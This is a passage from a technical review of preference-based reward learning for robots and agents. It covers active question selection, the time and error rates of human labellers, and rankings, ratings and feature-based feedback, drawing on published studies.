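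Extra demonstrations did not always help. Three worked better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving, but worse for the robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give for the arm, and that several poor ones make the program more confident in the wrong weights. The coffee robot's owner could cause the same problem by demonstrating the detour past the window three times. Later comparisons could correct the error, but the program would need more of them.

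In one study, 15 people each trained a real robot arm twice, once using five demonstrations and standard inverse reinforcement learning, and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and more of them would choose DemPref again. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and some robots trained only on demonstrations learned to put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that they never reached for the goal.

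However, people did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. It took about 45 seconds to compute each question, so a person answering 15 questions waited more than 11 minutes. Christiano and colleagues reported that people took 3 to 5 seconds to compare short clips. At that rate, a person could have answered about ten random questions while DemPref computed one. Judging a robot arm's whole movement takes longer, but the comparison shows that a program can ask fewer questions without saving the person any time.

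The order of demonstrations and questions also matters. Bıyık and colleagues show that demonstrations should come first because, in theory, a demonstration gives the same information whenever the person provides it, but a program that has already seen it can choose better questions. Their argument assumes that the program correctly models how the demonstrator makes mistakes, which is the assumption most likely to fail for somebody with fixed bad habits.

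### Choosing several questions at once

Another way to reduce the waiting is to choose a batch of questions in one calculation and update the belief only after the person has answered all of them. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) introduced this approach, with several approximate methods that require few questions and little time to compute them.

However, the program cannot use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose later ones. If it took the ten highest-scoring pairs, they might all be versions of the same question. In the example above, asking about the shortcut gives 0.71 bits, while a near-copy of that question adds only 0.17. A useful batch therefore contains questions that differ from one another.

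*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) meets this requirement with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members are dissimilar. One version starts with the query expected to remove the most volume, then adds others. The researchers tuned it on 100 random reward functions and tested it on another 100. They suggest that users could also tune it on simulated rewards before asking a real person any questions. Batch methods also work with information gain, because they don't depend on which measure the program uses to score a question.

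### Neural reward models

All these methods use a probability distribution over a handful of weights. A neural network may have thousands or millions of weights, which makes it much harder to work out which combinations fit the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose comparisons by how much several networks disagreed about them, but found that this made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random. One likely reason is that disagreement among a few networks is only a rough measure of what the answers leave uncertain, and some of it comes from chance differences in training.

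*UBP2*, the planning method that sends a robot towards uncertain situations, has its own rule for choosing pairs. Nabail and colleagues score each pair by adding the predicted probability that the first clip is better, averaged over several networks, to the spread of that prediction across the networks. This avoids ties but can favour questions with obvious answers. If two networks stood for the two candidates in the table above, every pair except the equal clean trips would score 0.95, including the pair of short and long clean trips, which would teach the program nothing.

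The rule still worked well in practice. On difficult robot-arm tasks with simulated answers, it outperformed selection by disagreement and by entropy. When Nabail and colleagues switched it off, average success during training across ten tasks fell from 76.1 to 69.3 per cent. It may help because it directs questions towards promising behaviour as well as uncertain behaviour. But outperforming disagreement and entropy does not show that it beats random choice, since disagreement had not reliably done so.

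Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested that comparison directly. To make the problem smaller, their program first trains a network on eight answers, records how its weights move, and keeps the 200 directions that account for most of the movement. Within this smaller space, the belief is a bell-shaped distribution. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, adjusts it after each answer. The program can then draw 100 complete networks from the belief and use them to calculate information gain.

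They compared this method with four other ways of representing a network's uncertainty on 12 tasks involving simulated walking robots, robot hands and mazes. Each run used 60 further simulated answers, roughly 5 to 15 per cent of them wrong. The score reflects how well, and how early in the run, the reward model predicted answers to new questions. The table gives the difference in score between choosing questions by information gain and choosing them at random.

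| How the program represents uncertainty | Chosen minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter in a smaller space | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Bell curve around the fitted weights (Laplace approximation) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling only the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

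Choosing questions clearly helped three of the five methods, including the separately trained networks that most researchers use. For their own method, Zhou and Biyik conclude that chosen questions did about as well as random ones. But that method with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the five separately trained networks with chosen questions. Improving how the program learned from each answer therefore raised the score more than choosing the questions carefully.

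The measure used to choose questions also affected the results. Neither the Kalman filter nor last-layer sampling did better than with random questions when the program chose by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain. Entropy has much the same flaw as volume removal, because it counts the program's uncertainty without subtracting the person's.

A full run with chosen questions took about 12 minutes using the Kalman filter and 13 hours using last-layer sampling. The Kalman filter took about 10 minutes with random questions, so choosing them added only about two seconds per question. A person would hardly notice that wait, so choosing the questions could be worthwhile even if the improvement is small.

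Better predictions did not clearly improve behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on rewards learned from chosen questions, all five methods gave similar results, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward.

Zhou and Biyik also repeated the reward-learning test with answers from crowd workers. All five methods predicted these answers poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single person cannot represent. Human mistakes that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model could have had the same effect. Learning a separate reward for each worker would help distinguish between these explanations.

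## How much time do people spend, and how often are their answers wrong?

Zhou and Biyik's test did not show whether their crowd workers wanted different things or made mistakes. Mistakes are easier to count in an Atari game because the official score shows which of two episodes went better.

### Crowd workers and the Atari rankings

Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare the same 12 episodes per game that T-REX had learned from in its main tests. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two episodes side by side, and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one as the label. They dropped a pair if the top answers tied or if "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs for each game. They then trained T-REX on the remaining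 pairs with the same settings as before.

| Game | Usable pairs | Wrong pairs | Accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX, crowd labels | T-REX, correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 59 | 7 | 88.1% | 32 | 253 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 9 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005 | 1,033 |
| Seaquest | 56 | 11 | 80.4% | 600 | 655 | 747 |
| Pong | 54 | 11 | 79.6% | −6 | −13 | −2 |
| Hero | 58 | 13 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
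| Q\*bert | 58 | 14 | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Beam Rider | 54 | 20 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Enduro | 58 | 24 | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 587 |

Across all eight games, people put 109 of the 456 usable pairs (24 per cent) in the wrong order. The paper's text gives the lowest accuracy as 63 per cent, but its table gives 58.6 per cent for Enduro. Random guessing on the 58 Enduro pairs would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues conclude that the Enduro labels were too noisy to learn from, and the contrast with the correct ranking supports this.

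T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, though these results are again from the best of three training runs. The wins in Beam Rider and Q\*bert are weak evidence that T-REX tolerates errors. In the D-REX tests, a policy rewarded only for staying alive also beat the demonstrator in those games, so a good score there may not depend much on the ranking. The wins in Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest are stronger evidence, although the margin in Seaquest is small. The workers got at least 80 per cent of the pairs right in all three. T-REX failed in Hero even with the correct ranking, so the workers' mistakes may not explain its failure there.

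Brown and colleagues expected the workers' accuracy to be a worst case, since the workers had not played the episodes themselves and some may have clicked at random. That seems reasonable, but taking the majority of six answers per pair should have removed much of the effect of random clicking. If each worker had independently been right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would have been right on about 91 per cent of the pairs it decided, but it was right on only 76 per cent. Either a typical worker was right only about 60 per cent of the time, or the workers tended to misjudge the same pairs, in which case paying for more votes would not have helped much.

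### How many wrong answers are too many?

Brown and colleagues also used a simulation to test how well T-REX tolerates ranking errors. They sorted nine recordings of the Hopper robot performing poorly by true return, swapped neighbours in the list at random, and counted how many of the 36 pairs were then in the wrong order. Over nine runs at each noise level, T-REX performed fairly well with up to about 15 per cent of pairs wrong. Among the crowd-worker results, only Breakout has an error rate below that level, and Space Invaders is just above it.

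The simulated errors were probably milder than human ones. Swapping neighbours in a ranking mostly misorders recordings of similar quality and always leaves a consistent ranking, whereas majority votes on separate pairs can contradict each other. For the coffee robot, misordering two clean trips of 12 and 13 squares would do little damage. Ranking a trip across the rug above a clean trip of the same length would be worse, because it contradicts the penalty on rugs.

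Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of error on their button-pressing task. One simulated comparer followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it mostly erred on close pairs. The other flipped a fixed share of its answers, including obvious ones, and no reward function can account for these flips. When the share of flipped answers rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the standard method's success rate fell from 16 to 2 per cent. With an engineer's rough guess at the reward added to the method, the same rise cut the success rate from 99 to 46 per cent.

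Ibarz and colleagues found that their contractors made mistakes at rates of 5 to 10 per cent. When they gave a simulated comparer similar error rates, performance fell little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge. No single error rate seems safe for every task. A rate of 15 per cent was tolerable in Hopper but ruined performance on a button-pressing task, although the two tests used different methods and different kinds of error.

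### Why 66 comparisons can take longer than 3,400

Brown and colleagues contrast the 66 or fewer comparisons T-REX needs with the 3,400 labels behind the results of Ibarz and colleagues. A comparison and a label involve different amounts of work, because a T-REX comparison covers two whole episodes, while Ibarz and colleagues used clips of 1.7 seconds.

The times below assume that an episode lasts 60 seconds and that workers watch both episodes side by side, in full and at normal speed, then answer at once. The 60 seconds is a guess, but plausible for poor play. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, expert demonstrations for Breakout lasted 78 seconds on average and scored an average of 38 points, slightly more than the best T-REX demonstration. The last column converts the times into clip comparisons at Ibarz and colleagues' assumed rate of 750 an hour.

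| Answers collected per game | Judgements | Hours | Clip comparisons in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per pair | 66 | 1.1 | 825 |
| Six per pair | 396 | 6.6 | 4,950 |
| Six per pair in each left–right order | 792 | 13.2 | 9,900 |

The crowd-worker test needed at least 396 judgements per game, and possibly 792, because the description of the experiment mentions all 132 ordered pairs of videos. With 396 judgements, the crowd workers would have spent longer than it takes to answer 3,400 clip questions if the episodes lasted more than about 41 seconds. If one reliable judge answered once per pair, the judging would take longer than the clip questions only if the episodes lasted more than four minutes.

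Workers may stop watching once the answer is obvious. Much of this time goes to comparing every pair, which a ranking does not require. The coffee robot's owner could watch 12 one-minute trips once each, take notes, and rank them, all in perhaps 15 minutes.

Christiano and colleagues used about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier methods that compared whole trajectories, but less than ten times as much human time. They found that the time people took to judge clips grew roughly in proportion to clip length, except for very short clips, where people first needed a moment to understand what they were seeing.

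### Measured times and consistency

User studies give a better idea of how long people take with longer videos. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 42 people to compare 115 pairs of videos, each up to about eight seconds long, in which a robot arm moves a can from a table to a bin. Half the participants used an ordinary screen showing two videos. The other half used FARPLS, a labelling program that marks moments such as collisions, points out unusual features, starts with pairs that differ clearly, and gives feedback on the person's consistency. Ten of the pairs were repeats.

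| | Ordinary screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Time per pair | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |

A consistency of 79 per cent does not mean that 21 per cent of answers were wrong. If each answer departs from the person's settled preference with probability e, two answers to the same question agree with probability

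(1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 79 per cent then corresponds to an e of about 12 per cent, and agreement of 89 per cent to about 6 per cent. These are close to the mistake rates that Ibarz and colleagues observed. The estimates are rough because they treat all pairs as equally hard.

On the same assumption, an answer given on the ordinary screen carries at most 0.47 bits of information and an answer given with FARPLS at most 0.68. That is 43 per cent more information for 39 per cent more time, so FARPLS made each answer more reliable but hardly changed the amount of information people gave per minute. The extra time per answer could still be worthwhile for methods that are sensitive to errors. The study does not show which part of FARPLS helped, since the two groups also saw their pairs in a different order and received different feedback.

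Consistent answers can also be wrong, since someone who never notices the can brushing the table will give the same mistaken answer twice. Confidence is a poor guide to either consistency or accuracy, because the two groups reported similar confidence (4.8 and 5.3 out of 7) despite their difference in consistency.

### What makes a comparison hard

Before building FARPLS, Lyu and colleagues watched 12 other people compare 36 pairs and then interviewed them. The participants took about 26 seconds per pair and described several difficulties.

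Many participants did not know at first what to look for. One considered a knocked-over can a serious failure until they saw the robot pick up a fallen can, which changed their priorities. Others could not tell whether a path was long until they had seen the usual range of path lengths. Early answers may therefore follow a different standard from later ones, but the Bradley–Terry fit assumes they all reflect one fixed goal.

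People also missed details. One participant overlooked a light collision between the can and the table. Some features participants cared about, such as grip force, are not visible in a video.

Participants got bored quickly. One called the task "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left. In the main study, people got faster as they went on. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the task, though people also speed up when they stop looking closely.

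People also sometimes say that two clips are too similar to judge. Many methods discard that answer, but *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build a map of the clips, with indistinguishable clips close together and clearly different ones far apart. To avoid very similar pairs, it then mostly shows people pairs that are far apart on the map.

Mu and colleagues tested this with a simulated comparer that skips close pairs. On a drawer-opening task, CLARIFY succeeded 84 per cent of the time and OPRL, an earlier method, 73 per cent. When the comparer skipped pairs more readily, the figures were 79 and 47 per cent, although OPRL's results varied widely between runs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The obvious risk is that a pair can be easy to judge because everybody already knows the answer. CLARIFY partly guards against this by choosing, among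 the remaining pairs, those for which its reward networks' predictions differ most.

*PAWS* (2026) tests a preference-based method on two robot-arm tasks. Ten people who were not authors each made 50 comparisons per task, for a total of 500 per task. They had no tie option, even for close pairs, so every answer gave the program a preference to learn from. But a person who sees no difference has to guess, and the program then learns from the guess as if it were a preference.

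### What the main methods cost

The table lists these studies alongside earlier ones. Times marked with an asterisk are estimates, based on one-minute episodes for the crowd workers and 750 answers an hour for the rest.

| Study and task | Comparisons | What people watched | Answers per comparison | Human time | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, one Atari game | 66 | Whole episodes | At least 6 | 6.6 hours\* | Crowd workers |
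| Christiano and colleagues, one robot task | 700 | Clips of 1–2 seconds | 1 | Under 1 hour | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 5,500 | Clips of 1–2 seconds | 1 | About 5 hours | Contractors |
| Ibarz and colleagues, one Atari game | 6,800 | Clips of 1.7 seconds | 1 | About 9 hours\*, plus demonstrations | Contractors or simulated |
| Palan and colleagues, robot arm | 15 | Whole arm movements | 1 | Over 11 minutes of waiting, plus answers and a demonstration | Study participants |
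| Lyu and colleagues, ordinary screen | 435 | Videos of up to 8 seconds | About 5 | 7.9 hours | 21 study participants |
| Cao and colleagues, opening a window | 400 per run | Clips of 50 steps | 1 | About half an hour\* | Five volunteers |
| *PAWS*, one robot-arm task | 500 | Short robot videos | 1 | About 40 minutes\* | Ten volunteers or paid labellers |

The number of comparisons is a poor guide to the time people spent. The crowd-worker test had the second-fewest comparisons in the table and one of the longest times. Most of that time came from collecting six answers for each pair, which the clip-based studies did not do.

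Some researchers now report time directly. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures the average time per question for each method and plots performance against minutes of feedback. Time per question matters in this study because a rival method uses simpler labels, which take less time than comparisons. The methods that used comparisons still performed considerably better after 20 minutes of feedback.

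Information per hour would be a fairer measure than time alone because it accounts for errors. A person who gives 750 answers an hour, with one in ten wrong, can supply at most about 400 bits an hour. This agrees with Ibarz and colleagues' remark that people provide only a few hundred bits an hour.

### What a simulated comparer leaves out

A simulated comparer takes no time, is not affected by fatigue and has access to everything that affects the true reward. It also picks a winner where a person would call a tie. In Enduro, a car earns points continuously according to its speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. Ibarz and colleagues note that their simulated comparer still chose between such clips.

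Christiano and colleagues found that, on robot tasks, human answers were at least half as useful as simulated ones. By that measure, the 1,400 simulated answers that PEBBLE used for walking and running would correspond to roughly 1,400 to 2,800 human answers, or about two to four hours, which is quite manageable. PEBBLE's robot-arm tasks used up to 50,000 simulated answers. Replacing that many would take one person 67 hours even if each human answer were just as useful.

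More recent results suggest that a human answer is often only slightly less useful than a simulated one. The difference was small in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and in a study by Kharyal and colleagues, which used ratings. These tests compare the quality of the resulting behaviour but do not include the time people spent. Simulated experiments therefore probably understate human effort mainly by leaving out that time, along with the skipped and repeated questions.

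An answer that contradicts the true reward isn't always a mistake. Cao and colleagues' five volunteers were shown each clip's true return and could use it as a tiebreaker. The revised version of the study illustrates a kind of comparison in which most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return. A clip can score well and still look clumsy or roundabout to a person. A simulated comparer would always have picked the clip with the higher return, and an accuracy figure like the one for the Atari crowd workers would have counted the volunteers' answers as errors. That figure is fair for Atari, where the workers' job was to judge performance at the game, but it would be misleading for the coffee robot, because its owner decides what counts as a good delivery.

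### Work that the count of comparisons omits

**Making demonstrations.** Ibarz and colleagues used expert recordings totalling about 5.6 hours of play across nine games, not counting practice or any discarded attempts. T-REX's main demonstrations came from programs and took no human time, but an ordinary user would have to record 12 attempts.

Christiano and colleagues gave people one or two sentences of instructions per task, but finer judgements need longer instructions. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), people graded the quality of 908 successful robot attempts as high, medium or low. The researchers defined these grades separately for different tasks, including details such as how often a robot may drop an object. To limit fatigue, they spread the labelling over 15 days, with at most 160 attempts per session. A third expert settled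 disagreements between labellers. If two people graded every attempt first, the 908 labels required at least 1,816 judgements.

**Preparing the labellers.** Cao and colleagues gave each volunteer a task description and a practice round. In Lyu and colleagues' study, each session took 90 to 120 minutes, including about 22 minutes of labelling on the ordinary screen. The rest went on instructions, loading videos, a questionnaire and an interview. In total, participants spent between 31 and 42 hours in sessions to complete the 7.9 hours of labelling in the table, though someone using the method outside a study could skip the questionnaire and interview.

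**Discarding answers.** In the T-REX crowd-worker test, Brown and colleagues dropped 72 of the 528 pairs across the eight games. Each pair had six answers, so at least 432 judgements produced no training data. At one minute each, these would have taken more than seven hours. The actual time may have been longer, because people tend to spend longest on the pairs they find hardest to judge.

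## Do longer rankings, ratings or feature questions make better use of a person's time?

If the coffee robot's owner watches two trips and picks the better one, the answer carries at most one bit of information. The owner has usually noticed more, for instance that both trips were poor, or that the rug was the reason for the choice. Researchers have designed richer questions to collect some of this, but these questions take longer to answer and are easier to get wrong. They too should therefore be judged by information per second rather than per question, though few studies report that figure.

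### The limit for each kind of question

A question with N possible answers yields at most log₂(N) bits of information. Four trips have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives up to 4.6 bits. The last column of the table assumes that each trip lasts a minute, that the owner watches one trip after another, and that answering takes no extra time.

| Question | Trips watched | Most bits possible | Bits per minute |
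|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two trips is better? | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which of four trips is best? | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rank four trips | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Grade one trip from 1 to 5 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Ranking four trips gives more information per minute than comparing two because the owner watches each trip once and then judges it against three others. Watching a pair side by side would double the comparison's rate to 1 bit per minute, almost the same as the ranking's. The figure for grades is the most optimistic because it assumes that all five grades are equally common. If nine trips in ten got the lowest grade and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, a grade would carry about 0.7 bits.

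When clips last a second or two, people spend more time thinking and clicking than watching. This could change the order of the rows, but whether it does has to be measured.

### Ranking several items at once

The usual model for a ranking is Plackett–Luce, the series of best-of-the-rest choices that Katkuri and colleagues applied to rankings by AI models. If a person ranks n trips in the order τ₁, τ₂, ..., τₙ, the probability of that ranking is

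P = ∏ₖ exp(R(τₖ)) / [exp(R(τₖ)) + exp(R(τₖ₊₁)) + ... + exp(R(τₙ))],

with k running from 1 to n − 1. Suppose three trips have returns of 2, 1 and 0. The person picks the best one first with probability 67 per cent and then the better of the other two with probability 73 per cent, so the whole ranking comes out right 49 per cent of the time. With only two trips, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

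A program can instead split a ranking of four into six pairs and use the ordinary loss. This treats the pairs as six independent answers, which could contain up to six bits, although the ranking contains at most 4.6. One mistake can also reverse several pairs. If the owner puts the best trip last, three of the six are wrong.

The best measurements of what rankings cost come from Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, who taught a program to tell positive words from negative ones. Their simplest question asked for the label of one word. Another asked people to pick the most positive word from a list and label it. The longest asked them to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words ended. They timed crowd workers on lists of two to eight words and fitted a straight line to each set of times:

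- picking one of n words took about 4.01 + 0.63n seconds
- ranking n words took about −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

Individual times varied widely around these lines. The number of words explained 11 per cent of the variation for picking and 37 per cent for ranking.

The table combines these times with the number of questions the program needed to classify 75 per cent of test words correctly, when it chose the words itself. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

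| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking four words cut the number of questions by 85 per cent but the time by only 42 per cent. Picking one of four saved about as much time.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also estimated the information per second for each question and list length. Ranking gave more than picking at every length, and its rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered. Picking was most efficient with three words. Choosing questions by information per second cut learning time by more than 57 per cent compared with labels alone. However, the time for ranking ten words was an extrapolation, because nobody had measured it. When the researchers tried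 a different set of response times, the best question became picking one of two words. A screen design that changes response times could therefore change which question to ask.

People supplied only the timings. In the learning experiments, simulated annotators drew their answers from existing human scores for each word, so the results leave out any extra mistakes people make in long rankings. The attention checks suggest that such mistakes matter. Of 101 participants, 18 failed at least one simple check on the picking questions and 38 failed at least one on the ranking questions, even though these checks used only two words. A ranking answer has more parts to get right, which is the difficulty with longer questions.

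None of the tasks involved robot trajectories. A person can take in a list of words at a glance and look back at it, but has to watch a trip and remember it. A fifth trip takes the owner another minute to watch whether the question asks for the best trip or a full ranking, which favours the ranking, but remembering five trips may cause more errors. The 57 per cent saving therefore can't be carried over to videos, and long rankings look most promising for still images or short clips that fit on one screen.

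### Ratings

To rate a trip, the owner watches it and grades it, for example as bad, neutral or good. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a person has to assess two trajectories to make a comparison but only one to give a rating. A grade can also record that a trip was bad, whereas someone comparing two bad trips can only prefer one or call it a tie.

An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), sets boundaries between the grades in advance and pulls the predicted return of every recording towards the middle of its grade. This distorts the reward if recordings with the same grade differ in quality. R4, the method Kharyal and colleagues introduced, uses only the order of the grades. It repeats four steps:

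1. Pick one recording from each grade.
2. Add up the predicted rewards along each recording.
3. Rank the totals, starting from 0 for the lowest.
4. Square the difference between each recording's rank and its grade, and average the squares.

If three recordings have grades 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The correct order gives a loss of zero. Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a small change to the reward function usually doesn't change them, and the loss has no useful gradient for training. R4 instead uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually as the totals change.

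If the grades contain no errors, a reward function has the lowest loss exactly when it scores every recording above all recordings with lower grades. Ratings therefore supply the same kind of information as comparisons, but faster. Grading a hundred recordings, spread evenly over five grades, determines the order of 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. It doesn't determine the order within each grade or the size of the step between grades.

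Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks against RbRL and the comparison methods PEBBLE, SURF and the later QPA. On each task, every method received the same number of simulated answers. The table gives the true return late in training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
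| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 beat all three methods that learn from comparisons on every task, and it would have required a person to watch only half as many clips. But the simulated ratings were much finer than most people's. Early in training they used up to 17 grades without mistakes, and a grade on that scale can carry up to 4.1 bits of information, against 1 bit for a comparison. Using ratings does not by itself explain the result, since RbRL also learned from ratings and did worse than every comparison method on two tasks.

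Kharyal and colleagues then had eight people rate clips of a reaching arm, a hopping robot or both. R4 learned from 100 ratings per person and task. Its hopping policies averaged 1,410, compared with 724 for RbRL, and it also did better with the arm. Participants put the workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that people can rate robot clips comfortably, but not that rating makes better use of their time than comparing, since nobody made comparisons.

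The participants chose their own number of grades, from 4 to 12, and could extend the scale if they saw behaviour worse than any before. They had read a description of typical good and bad behaviour. The owner of a new robot would have no such guide, and might grade the first trip "good" but want to change that grade after the fifth. R4 is robust to small errors of this kind. In a simulated balancing task, it performed as well when 80 per cent of the grades were moved by one step as RbRL did when 10 per cent were.

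Ratings should work well for long recordings, where watching takes most of the time, and for judges who already know what range of behaviour to expect. Comparisons are still useful for separating two attempts that would get the same rating.

### Ranking regions of a map

*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) describes a program, CLRVis, that lets a person judge hundreds of states at once. It takes 2,000 states from the robot's recent behaviour and draws each as a dot on a flat map. States that look alike, or that the current reward model scores alike, appear close together. The person hovers over a dot to see an image of its state, draws loops around groups of similar quality, and ranks the groups. The program then treats every state in a higher-ranked group as better than every state in a lower-ranked one.

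Five groups of 50 states produce 25,000 comparisons this way. Most of them are redundant, so they provide far less information than 25,000 independent comparisons would. The person also adds errors whenever a loop includes a few states that don't belong.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLRVis with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that asks about pairs of single images. CLRVis matched the pairwise method's best performance with 22 minutes of human time instead of 56 for moving an arm to a point, and 30 minutes instead of 208 for getting HalfCheetah to stand on its head. In a third task, curling a swimming robot into a horseshoe, both methods succeeded quickly and CLRVis had no clear advantage.

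Most of this evidence comes from simulation. The researchers assumed that each pairwise answer took 3 seconds and estimated the time for a map from a few rounds that one person timed. They also gave the pairwise method error-free answers, which favoured that method. A person tested CLRVis on the arm and the swimmer, with results about as good as the simulated ones or better, but nobody tested the pairwise method with a person.

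The method works only when a single image shows how good a state is. The coffee robot's owner could take a few seconds to circle all the images with the robot on the rug, but no single image shows that a trip was too long. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking people to give each group a number, and people had difficulty doing so.

### Asking which feature mattered

Suppose the owner prefers the 8-square trip that avoids the rug to the 6-square trip with two squares on it. This preference fits a reward function that penalizes the rug, but it also fits one that ignores the rug and rewards the robot for every square it enters. If the owner adds that the rug was the reason, the second explanation becomes much less likely. Such reasons can therefore help the robot avoid learning spurious features, as well as save time.

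Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added this question to each comparison. They assume that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in return. In the example, the rug contributes 20 and the number of squares only 2, so the owner should almost always name the rug. Their program uses both answers to update its belief about the weights. With seven features, as in their driving simulator, the feature question can provide up to 2.8 bits in addition to the comparison's one bit.

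Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with an added feature question, then judged the resulting driving styles in new situations. They chose the style learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. The group was small, and the gain per minute is unknown because Basu and colleagues did not report how long the answers took.

The extra question may also have made the comparisons more reliable. Under a choice model fitted to data from a pilot with a few users, people would spot a difference of 1 in return 83 per cent of the time with plain comparisons and more than 99 per cent with feature questions. Thinking about reasons could have helped, but the pairs were also easier to judge, because the program favoured pairs that differed in only a few features when it was going to ask for a reason.

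People don't always know why they prefer something. In simulation, the program learned better when users who were unsure could skip the feature question. It did much worse when it tried to predict the skips while choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect the cause was volume removal, the rule it used to select questions.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, went further by also using the features people don't mention. If someone explains a choice by colour and smell, the program infers that the other features did not matter for that choice. It then creates more comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two options and keeping the same answer. If four unmentioned features differ, one comparison becomes 16. The inference can be wrong if several small differences together decided the choice.

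They tested this with 36 crowd workers choosing between mushrooms that differed in six features. Each group of 12 answered 30 questions of one type:

- a plain comparison
- a comparison plus a preference on every feature
- both of these plus a description of what mattered

The third type led to the most accurate reward, especially when few features mattered. Participants who gave a preference on every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than the plain-comparison group, and took significantly longer. Those who also wrote a description showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time.

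This last result is odd, because the third type contains everything in the second and adds writing. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural than going through every feature. The result could also come from differences between the three groups of 12 people, and a non-significant difference in groups this small does not show that writing the description takes no extra effort. The participants were also using a scoring rule they had been given, not judging by their own tastes.

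Feature questions need features that people can recognise and name. They suit tasks where those features can be listed, such as comparing driving styles or choosing between flights. To use them with a neural network that works from camera images, somebody must first connect the network's inputs to words.

### Letting people name their own criteria

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show a person two full recordings of a robot arm. The person names any criteria, such as speed or carefulness, instead of using a fixed list, and picks the better recording on each. A single network learns to score a recording on the criterion it receives as text, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The robot's policy also receives the criteria and a target score for each, so a user can ask for high scores on all of them.

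Feature questions were designed for cases where an overall choice is difficult. For example, a robot moving toast to a plate may use its fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. People may disagree about which attempt is better overall but agree on which is more hygienic.

Across four tasks on a real robot, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method started from recordings of varying quality and beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per task. In a simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg, but the demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. The trained policy placed the nut on the right-hand peg faster than any demonstration had, so it combined the good parts of different imperfect attempts.

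For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 judgements, about five per pair. Each judgement took roughly half as long as a single overall comparison, because several judgements shared the same viewing. At that rate, a pair took about 2.5 times as long and produced five times as many answers. The information gained per minute rose by less than a factor of two, because a recording that is better on one criterion is often better on others.

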